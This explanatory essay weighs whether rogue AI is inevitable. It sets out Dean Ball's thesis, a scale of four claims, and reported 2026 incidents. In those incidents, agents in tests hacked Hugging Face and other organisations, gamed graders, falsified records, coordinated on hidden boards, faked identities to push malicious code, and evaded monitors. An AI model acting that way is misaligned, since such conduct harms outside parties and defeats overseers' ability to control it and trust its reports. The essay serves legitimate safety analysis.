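# Is rogue AI inevitable, and what would it mean to plan for it?

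## What exactly is said to be inevitable?

A rogue AI is an AI system that takes consequential actions no responsible human authorised. Worries about machines escaping human control go back to the founders of computing, including Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, and most people who share the worry want to prevent such an escape. Some writers on AI policy instead hold that AI systems outside anyone's control will exist whatever companies and governments do, and that planning should start from that assumption. This claim covers several distinct predictions, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

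### Agents, weights and misalignment

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Training repeatedly adjusts those strengths using large quantities of data. The resulting numbers, called weights, are for practical purposes the model, so anyone with a copy of them and enough compute (the chips and electricity needed to train or run a model) can run it. Some companies keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that users can also remove such a model's safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring.

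An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. A chatbot stops after answering a question, while an agent might read a company's code, rewrite part of it, run the tests and hand some of the work to other agents before anyone looks at the result.

Developers train an agent rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what the training will produce. An AI system is misaligned when its behaviour or aims differ from what its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that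 an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers.

To count as rogue, a system has to take a consequential step that no responsible person approved, so misalignment on this scale is not enough. The system need not be conscious or have motives of its own. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay on AI catastrophe, finds little evidence that agents in recent incidents acted of their own volition. Even if that is right, the incidents can still count as rogue AI.

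### Ball's thesis

Dean Ball made the case for inevitability in "On the Loose", an essay published around 1 September 2026 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, and in June Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new OpenAI team called Strategic Futures. The essay is not company policy. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Ball told readers that even his posts on OpenAI's website reflect only his own views.

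Ball writes that there will sooner or later be agents that pay for their own compute and whose weights sit in no single place where a human could shut them down, and that at least some of them will be rogue. He thinks no regulation, including a ban on open-weight models, will solve the problem, because the abilities that let an agent sustain itself are largely the ones that make it useful, and because nobody can impose good alignment on every AI company on Earth. He does not welcome this outcome, but he predicts it without hedging, though he gives no date beyond "soon". He is slightly less certain about the past, writing that there was "probably" nothing anyone could have done.

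Ball separates rogue agents from sovereign ones. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the networks of the AI company Hugging Face without any human's knowledge or approval. Ball calls those agents rogue but not sovereign, because their weights never left OpenAI's hardware, which somebody could have switched off. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reaches the same conclusion because the agents earned nothing, held no funds and bought no compute.

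A self-sovereign agent, by contrast, pays for its own computing and keeps itself running without any human owner. Ball takes the term from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, who require four properties:

- The agent can perform tasks without real-time human oversight.
- It can acquire and spend enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
- It can copy or move itself between computer systems, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
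- It can change its strategies and tools as conditions change.

Ball's paraphrase is stronger than the original in one respect, because it describes an agent that can decide what it wants to do. Qu and colleagues require only that the agent work unsupervised, so an agent could meet their definition while faithfully pursuing a goal its creator had set. Ownership may also be unclear, since they expect that early versions will probably share their earnings with their developers. The word "inevitable" comes from Ball, while Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a "near-term possibility".

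Ball insists that a sovereign agent need not be rogue. It might do freelance work, pay for its servers and break no law. Nobody owns such an agent or approves each thing it does, so it is less clear what counts as authorisation. The sensible reading is that people authorise it in the general way they authorise a stranger's business, through the law, platform rules and customers' consent. The agent is rogue when it acts outside those limits.

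### Two other ways to draw the line

Other writers use the same terms for different events. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. This definition does not depend on authority or ownership, so it includes a superintelligent weapon that obeys a genocidal owner, a case Bengio discusses. It presumably excludes the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because nothing they did came near that scale of harm.

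Bengio started from the premises that human brains are biological machines and that a computer with human-level learning ability would surpass them. He concluded that people could build a potentially rogue AI once they knew the principles of superintelligence, but added that this did not mean anyone would.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A rogue agent that a technician can switch off within the hour does not meet this definition. Bengio and colleagues hold that loss of control would require AI systems with the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026, they judged that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities.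 They also reported wide disagreement among experts. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never develop these abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Their analysis excludes a slower kind, which they call passive loss of control. In this case, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control, even if no system escapes.

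### Four claims

A person who says that rogue AI is inevitable might therefore mean any of the following:

1. Some AI will act without authority.
2. Some AI will keep running with no owner.
3. Some ownerless AI will do serious harm.
4. Humanity will lose control for good.

Each claim is stronger than the one before because more has to happen for it to come true. Claim 1 requires only that one agent take one unauthorised action that matters, and the episode might be over within minutes. OpenAI has already conceded this claim, describing agents able to "take dangerous actions that no human directed" in a statement quoted in PJ Media's *Sam Altman's Most Serious Warning About AI Yet. Is It Hype?* (2026).

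Claim 2 requires an agent to keep finding money and compute month after month, and to survive any attempts to remove it. Claim 3 adds serious harm, so it excludes a world in which ownerless agents earn just enough from odd jobs to keep running, or in which people shut down the dangerous ones before they do much harm. Claim 4 is much stronger, because every human response would have to fail, including those nobody has thought of yet, and there could be no recovery later.

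The later claims do not always entail the earlier ones. Claim 3 entails claim 2, but ownerless agents could all obey the law, which would make claim 2 true without supporting claim 1. Claim 4 could also come true by the passive route, without any ownerless AI. In every case, though, evidence for one claim does not establish the next. For example, an agent that breaks into a company's network for a week has not shown that it could pay its own bills for a year.

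Ball asserts the first three claims. He is most definite that ownerless agents will exist and that some will be rogue. He is slightly more tentative about harm. His "guess" is that many of these agents will commit or facilitate crime, since crime sometimes pays better than gig work, but he calls himself highly uncertain about the balance between crime and honest trade.

He does not assert claim 4. In "On the Loose" he says that he does not think the end of human existence is likely, a point he had argued at length a few months before in *2023*, which despite its title dates from 2026. In that essay, Ball maintained that a misaligned AI bent on taking over the world would fail even if nobody had built any safeguards against it. He distinguishes intelligence from knowledge, using the example of a dry planet about to gain rainfall. No amount of intelligence, he contends, could work out the exact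 courses of its future rivers any faster than the rain would carve them. To take over the world, he argues, an AI would have to deal with many such systems, raise capital, find out things people deliberately hide and get past procedures with human oversight built in.

One reader replied beneath the essay that this sets the bar far too high. A takeover would not require predicting rivers, the reader argued, and might need only politics, industrial construction and weapons, all of which humans already manage without superhuman foresight. The reply seriously weakens the river argument, but it does less to weaken Ball's point about capital and human oversight, at least while people still run the economy. The main question is whether AI systems will come to do all the work an economy needs, because an AI would then no longer depend on human cooperation to survive.

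Ball took up that prospect in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026. The published text, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, describes companies whose AI systems outperform human managers so thoroughly that competition drives the owners to give up control. If this happened across the world economy, it would end what Ball calls human primacy. This is a version of claim 4 by the passive route, and he thinks much of the AI industry privately regards it as settled. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience "I detest the sense of inevitability", while admitting that he could be wrong about where competition leads. Ball himself calls ownerless AI inevitable, but he objects strongly when others use the word for the loss of human control. The long-run danger he ranks highest is the concentration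 of power, in which a state with automated soldiers and tax revenue from data centres no longer needs its people's consent, and this could happen even if every AI system were under perfect control.

Others use the word differently. In *Delegation and Destruction*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama writes of a "virtual inevitability" that people will delegate more and more authority to autonomous machines. This is a forecast about human choices, and such delegation could make any of the four claims true or, if people delegate with care, none beyond the first.

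### Some systems or most, certain or likely

Even when the four claims are kept separate, the word "some" can be misread. Ball's prediction has the form "some system, some day". Such predictions easily come true, because a small chance for each system adds up over many systems and years. They are also hard to refute, because a year without a rogue system doesn't rule out a later one. And we can learn little from them about AI in general, since an ownerless agent may exist while nearly every other agent has an owner and does what the owner wants. Ball does not predict that most systems will go rogue, which would be a far bolder claim. He finds it "deeply unclear" how many self-sovereign agents there will be, and allows for a future in which there are few because operating independently pays so badly.

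A prediction about the most capable system is different from both. If the strongest models stay under control, their owners can use them to find copies of a weaker model that has escaped and fix the security holes it exploits. Nobody has that advantage if the strongest model is the one that escapes. Bengio's 2023 argument was about superintelligent AI, so it is a prediction of this kind. Ball's position is harder to classify. He writes of swarms of agents that will soon be smarter than humans, yet he also suggests that people might want more open-weight models for self-defence, which would help only if the defenders' models could compete with the rogue ones.

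"Inevitable" is also ambiguous. It can mean certain whatever anyone does, or likely if nothing changes. Ball intends the stronger meaning for the existence of rogue, ownerless agents. He does not treat their number or behavior as inevitable, and he expects laws and institutions to determine whether agents live mainly by useful work or by preying on people. His warning about loss of control is also conditional, since he says such an event is possible "if we do not act".

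Some critics reject the stronger meaning. One reader of "On the Loose" objected that employees of the companies building these systems were presenting their own choices as fate. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects technological determinism, roughly the idea that a technology fixes its own future and society can only adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies. This view directly contradicts claim 4, but it conflicts less with claim 2 than it first appears to. They aim to describe the median outcome, and a single exception would be enough to make Ball's prediction true.

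Whether claim 2 is certain or only likely affects where effort should go. Prevention makes a rogue AI less likely to arise. Containment stops an AI system already out of control from acting or spreading, and resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. If claim 2 is certain whatever anyone does, prevention can delay ownerless agents or limit their numbers, but containment and resilience must deal with those that arise. If claim 2 is only likely on present habits, prevention might still succeed outright, and a government that gave up on prevention would help bring about the outcome it predicted. Ball has not given up on prevention. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reported that, within two weeks of the essay, he was calling for an end to the "race" in AI development and for governments to focus together on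 alignment, security and monitoring.

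## What have AI agents already done without authority?

Claim 1, that some AI will act without authority, came true in the summer of 2026. By the end of July, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In early August, a British government institute reported that agents it was testing had tried to deceive strangers on the internet. All of this happened during cybersecurity tests, and in at least two of the three cases the testers had deliberately switched off some safeguards. People disagree about what these incidents prove, mostly because they disagree about how much the test conditions matter.

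### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The attack on it grew out of a test called ExploitGym, which gives an agent a program with a known security flaw and asks it to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company ran the test without some of the safeguards on its public products so that it could measure its models' full hacking ability. It relied on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to keep the agents away from the internet and from its own systems.

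Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. When an agent could not solve its task as intended, it often kept looking for another way to get a passing score. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release.

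There had been signs of trouble for two months. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it did not have and left a note on an internal OpenAI service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet. An internal team noticed both the board and the internet access at about that time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers who handled the crash did not yet understand what the board was or why it mattered.

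Most of what outsiders know about the following week comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two staff members and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that on the evening of 8 July an agent with an impossible task had started a new message board by asking for help. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

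Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the flaw. But they had read the published paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to make the cheating look legitimate. Some falsified parts of their records, though METR found only small, obvious attempts at this. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

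The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents were looking for records on the company's servers that might show how the grader worked. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning agents began extracting data from the company's servers, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands there. Roughly 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of those already established on the board when the attack began. They gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, read a limited amount of private data and downloaded four private collections of code. In its own analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause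 investigations*.

The agents wrote out their reasoning before acting, and many recorded that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One of these went on anyway, reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few declined to join. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it judged the email to be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). In the records, the investigators found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

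The findings about the agents' reasoning are less certain than the counts of agents and messages. The team had about 1,300 records to study, many extremely long, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of the material. About 5% of the attacking agents also ran on this model. METR warned that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had misled the team. OpenAI could also remove confidential details before publication. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, noted in a summary under the same title that the agreement with OpenAI excluded several questions, including how well the company's safeguards had worked and how far the agents had got into its systems.

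### Who noticed, and how it ended

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, and that Hugging Face had itself used AI to detect and analyse it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. By the time OpenAI realised the agents were its own, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

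Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the delay to inadequate monitoring, which never alerted the researchers running the test. A separate attack on OpenAI's own network finally drew the company's attention. On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual activity there, and OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of one of its research clusters. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

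By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week, although nobody at OpenAI had decided to end it. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI began its own shutdown in the early hours of 20 July, when responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled the parts of the service that hosted the board. By 23 July staff reported that everything running on that family of research models had stopped, but on 29 July they found one more version of the model still in use and shut it down too.

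None of this made the agents independent. Ball and ITWeb both pointed out that the agents earned no money and bought no compute, and that their weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware. The agents ran commands on machines belonging to others, including one that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, but they used those machines as relays for traffic and a base for the attack. Each agent also had a fixed budget for its task and stopped when it ran out.

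The agents' work outlasted individual agents, which is the closest the incident comes to claim 2, that some AI will keep running with no owner. The agent that started the board had a limited budget, so it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and far more budget, which then directed much of the cheating. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. No human had approved the project, but it continued only because OpenAI kept starting new agents and paying for them.

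### Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents found in a review of the company's past tests. In these incidents, Claude models reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a test environment run by another company, then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models included Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet.

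The review covered more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, so incidents this serious appear to be rare. Anthropic later checked recent tests of unreleased models run in its own sandboxes, and reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that no model had broken out to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had exploited various mistakes in how staff set up the sandboxes, but without compromising anything outside them. The company has since added a system that blocks apparent escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

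The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It had set agents a challenge on a simulated computer network and run the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they are poor evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

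That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

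AISI's monitoring caught the activity on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But the conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they could reach outsiders without escaping a sandbox. It had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the agents which uses of the internet were off limits. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but in other runs an agent misbehaved even though it had all the instructions it needed.

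### Is "rogue" the right word?

Newspapers and magazines quickly adopted the word "rogue", as in Scientific American's article on the AISI case, *AI agents went rogue again*. Sceptics think the word suggests a rebellion that never took place. The agents had no cause of their own and were trying, by bad means, to pass a test that humans had set them. Scientific American's earlier article, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, took a middle position, treating that hack as evidence that a powerful system is hard to contain when it pursues its objective far beyond what researchers intended.

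The incidents were unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools, though Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that commentators had asked whether they were. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and called in the FBI before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, and the British institute has no models to sell.

A better objection is that the testers were responsible. OpenAI gave persistent agents tasks that they could not complete, and its staff let a suspicious run continue in June. Anthropic and its partner failed to agree on whether a test environment was online. AISI gave internet access to agents with their filters off. On this view, the incidents are evidence of careless testing and reveal little about how AI agents behave in ordinary use. OpenAI gave the view some support when it described the attack as an outlier caused by a rare combination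 of events. Its experiments after the incident suggested that agents are more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI also calculated that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

These figures deserve some weight, but they come from the company whose safeguards failed, and OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. A hundredfold reduction also wouldn't be enough when a company runs very many agents. Suppose one agent in 20 would otherwise attack systems outside its task. The reduction would make that one in 2,000, so a test that launched 20,000 agents, as OpenAI's may well have done, could still produce ten attackers. Ten agents might achieve much less than 700, but a single attacker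 would be enough to satisfy claim 1.

The mistakes also keep recurring. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI closely, introduced the AISI report with the words "It happened again". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that the day before, OpenAI had described another model that escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Even within the Hugging Face incident, the agents built one message board in May, lost it in early July when OpenAI rebuilt the service, and had another running by the end of the second day after testing resumed. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI are among the world's most experienced testers. If they make such errors within a few months of one another, less careful organisations will presumably make more.

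The model behind the attack developed its tendency to misbehave during training. Better-designed tests would have given the finished model fewer opportunities to act on that tendency, but would not have removed it. When OpenAI reviewed the training, it found that attempts to probe forbidden systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common as training went on. Training had sometimes rewarded this conduct. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score.

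A system is rogue if it acts without authorisation, whatever its motives. The attack on Hugging Face plainly qualifies, because the instructions limited each agent to the intended flaw, and OpenAI had no right to authorise a break-in at another company. The AISI case is a little less clear, since nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. AISI says its evidence is mixed and it cannot yet be certain when the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people. That matters a great deal for judging whether the agent was fully deceptive, but less for judging whether it had authority, because nobody at the institute had approved inventing identities to manipulate a stranger.

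### Starting a rogue deployment and keeping it going

METR had studied the harder question of persistence before any of these incidents became public. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed the potential for a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored them.

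METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a company that made shutting it down a high priority. METR found that agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts weeks, although they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to succeed or appear to succeed. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

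To test how well a company could monitor its agents, a METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Unlike the researcher, who could plan in private, today's models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. METR judged that monitors able to read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost at once. This protection depends on companies reading what their agents write, and OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

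The July attack is broadly consistent with METR's conclusions, although it was not strictly a rogue deployment. OpenAI's staff had knowingly launched the agents but had not approved their conduct. Agents misused the company's systems from 8 to 19 July, but for most of that period nobody was looking for them. Once OpenAI made stopping them a priority, it removed most of their access within days.

This offers little comfort. The agents were hiding from an automated grader and security software, and METR found that they rarely reasoned about avoiding detection by people. An attack by agents trying to escape human notice would probably have been harder to reconstruct. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and feared that it might be the last. The public record is also likely to be incomplete,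 at least until reporting rules require every developer to look for and disclose such incidents. Anthropic found its three only by going back through old tests.

None of the summer's incidents shows whether an agent could find its own hardware and money after losing access to a company's machines, which claim 2 requires. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months of its report. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon, and an agent that runs on an open-weight model would not need to steal its weights.

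## Why do some people think rogue AI cannot be prevented?

People who think rogue AI is inevitable can accept that better tests and closer monitoring might have stopped much of what happened in the summer of 2026. They argue that precautions would have to work everywhere, for every capable system, year after year, and they give five practical reasons to expect a failure somewhere. Claim 1, that some AI will act without authority, has already come true. The remaining question is how far each reason supports claim 2 (some AI will keep running with no owner), claim 3 (some ownerless AI will do serious harm) and claim 4 (humanity will lose control for good).

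### Nobody can make every developer comply

Ball's point that nobody can impose good alignment on every AI company would hold even if researchers solved the technical problem of alignment. Bengio noted in 2023 that somebody would still have to get everyone to follow the rules for building safe superintelligent AI. The argument has two premises: at least one developer able to build a powerful agent will skip or botch the safety work, and one such developer is enough to produce a rogue AI.

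One careless developer is enough to make claim 1 true. Claim 2 also requires that developer's agent to be able to escape and pay its own running costs, and careless developers may not have the most capable agents.

The other premise depends on how much safety costs companies. They don't have to be forced to adopt a method that improves their products, such as one that stops an agent from cheating on its tasks. They have much less reason to pay for protection against rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people. Partial adoption may also be insufficient. Bengio thinks a slight misalignment could do more damage as AI systems become more powerful than the humans around them. He did not conclude that prevention was hopeless, though, and hoped rival governments would agree on rules because a rogue AI would endanger all of them.

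### Some people want to release ownerless agents

Ball reports meeting people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who told him they intended to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Some regard this as performance art, while others firmly believe that mere computation can never be unsafe.

This is the most direct argument for claim 2, because these people want to create an ownerless agent, so no accident or misalignment is required. But the evidence is an anecdote about unnamed people, and they may not succeed. They could give an agent some money, a rented server and a copy of an open-weight model, but it would still have to earn more before the money ran out.

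Bengio had more violent people in mind, driven by hatred, a cult's teachings or psychosis. He thought that such people do limited damage today because they are rare and usually lack the means to kill on a vast scale. A public recipe for powerful AI would give them those means. Building a nuclear bomb takes a lot of money and expertise, whereas a hacker might only have to write instructions for a downloaded model. In 2023, Bengio added that AI was not yet capable enough to carry out genocidal instructions. The harm in his example would be enormous, but an AI that obeys a murderer still has an owner, so the example would not establish claim 3.

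States and criminal gangs have more ordinary reasons to build autonomous hacking agents. These agents can work around the clock and do the jobs of many specialists at once. Contact with human operators can give an attack away, so attackers who fear discovery have a reason to make their agents self-sufficient. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably backed by the Chinese state, in which AI agents did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. A year later, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that researchers at Google and Anthropic had found several new cases of state-backed and criminal hackers using swarms of agents.

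An agent that follows a spy agency's orders is a weapon, and it goes rogue only if the agency loses control of it. That could happen through a flaw in its training, an enemy hijacking its command channel, or unforeseen interactions with other agents. Attackers have misjudged simpler software before. Stuxnet, a malicious program aimed at Iran's nuclear facilities, spread to computers in several other countries. An autonomous agent that escaped its operators' control could make claims 2 and 3 both true, since its builders would have designed it to survive and do damage.

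### Long tasks give agents a reason to persist

An agent with a goal that takes months will fail if it loses its compute, money, login credentials or copies of itself, and a capable agent can work this out. Unless its training gives it a stronger reason to stop, it may protect those things, even from the people responsible for it. Ball applies this reasoning to any sufficiently capable agent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar point with the line "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that very different goals can require the same intermediate steps.

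Developers cannot easily remove the abilities involved because they are largely what customers pay for. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) makes the same point.

Bengio compares misaligned AI to a company. Society wants companies to supply useful goods without doing harm, but instead tells them to maximise profit within the law, which is easier to measure. Some companies then exploit loopholes, lobby for more convenient laws, or pollute and pay a fine smaller than the profit. An AI might similarly find a way to get its training reward by cheating. Bengio fears that continuing to collect the reward could then become its dominant goal.

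The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation relate. An agent can understand that more compute would help and still have no tendency to seize it.

The attack on Hugging Face offers evidence for both sides. Ball points out that the agents did not copy their weights or look for replacement compute, which they would have had reason to do if they had wanted to survive a shutdown. But they did hand their project to new agents. This fits the theory better than it may seem to, because an agent that cares only about a task does not need to survive if a successor can finish it.

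An agent's reason to persist also ends when its task does. An agent trying to pass one test has little use for a bank account, while an agent told to keep a business profitable indefinitely would always have a use for one. The argument therefore gets stronger as people give agents more open-ended work. It offers a motive for claim 2 but doesn't show that an agent would have the means. Claim 4 would also require showing that such an agent could overcome everyone who tried to stop it.

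### Competition rewards autonomy

A company that approves every step its AI agents take will work more slowly than a rival that checks the results once a week. If the extra freedom rarely causes trouble, the cautious company loses business. Armies face the same competitive pressure to supervise AI less closely.

AI developers face the same problem when deciding how fast to build stronger models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view among them that progress might soon have to slow, although no company could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would do better by cooperating, but each participant does better individually by refusing. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing development.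 Anthropic had previously committed to pausing work on potentially dangerous models, but in February 2026 it dropped that commitment for cases where a competitor had released a model as good or better, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026).

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, turned this pressure into an argument from evolution. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from two premises: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

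- **Variation:** individuals differ in their traits.
- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems meet all three conditions. Developers build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will generally do better, and other companies will imitate it. Similarly, an agent that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to remove.

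He supports the argument with the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)] / w̄

Here z might be how loosely rules bind an agent, w is the number of copies or successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term, a covariance, is positive if agents less tightly bound by rules leave more copies. The second term captures changes in z between an agent and its successors, and safety training could make it negative. The equation is true of any population, so it does not determine which term will be larger in magnitude.

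It also doesn't show how fast the change will be. If 1% of agents are of a type that leaves 10% more copies than the rest in each generation, that type will be in the majority after 49 generations. If each generation is a new product released every three months, this takes about 12 years. But Hendrycks worries about AI systems that modify and copy themselves, which might go through many generations within minutes.

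He concludes that the most influential AI agents are likely to be selfish, a much stronger claim than Ball's, which covers only some agents. This mainly supports the slow route to claim 4, in which people hand power to agents that still have owners. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives an example in which nothing appears to go wrong. An AI helps people build a successor that is more intelligent but harder to understand, and it counts as selfish because it has reduced human control.

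Critics doubt that selection will favour the traits Hendrycks fears. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and even sycophantic rather than dominant. Hendrycks has a partial answer, which is that merely appearing useful can also help an AI spread. An agent that flatters its user or hides its cheating from a grader may do well under human selection without being safe.

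Boudry and Friederich's more fundamental reply, in *The Selfish Machine?*, is that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that Hendrycks has not shown that AI development will be Darwinian enough to produce drives for survival and dominance. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the open environment does the selecting.

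Commercial AI today is much closer to breeding than to natural selection, since companies decide which models to train, copy and retire. Natural selection would work most freely on agents that already copied themselves without an owner's permission. This makes Hendrycks's argument weak support for claim 2, since it cannot easily explain where the first such agents would come from. It better explains why they might get worse once they existed.

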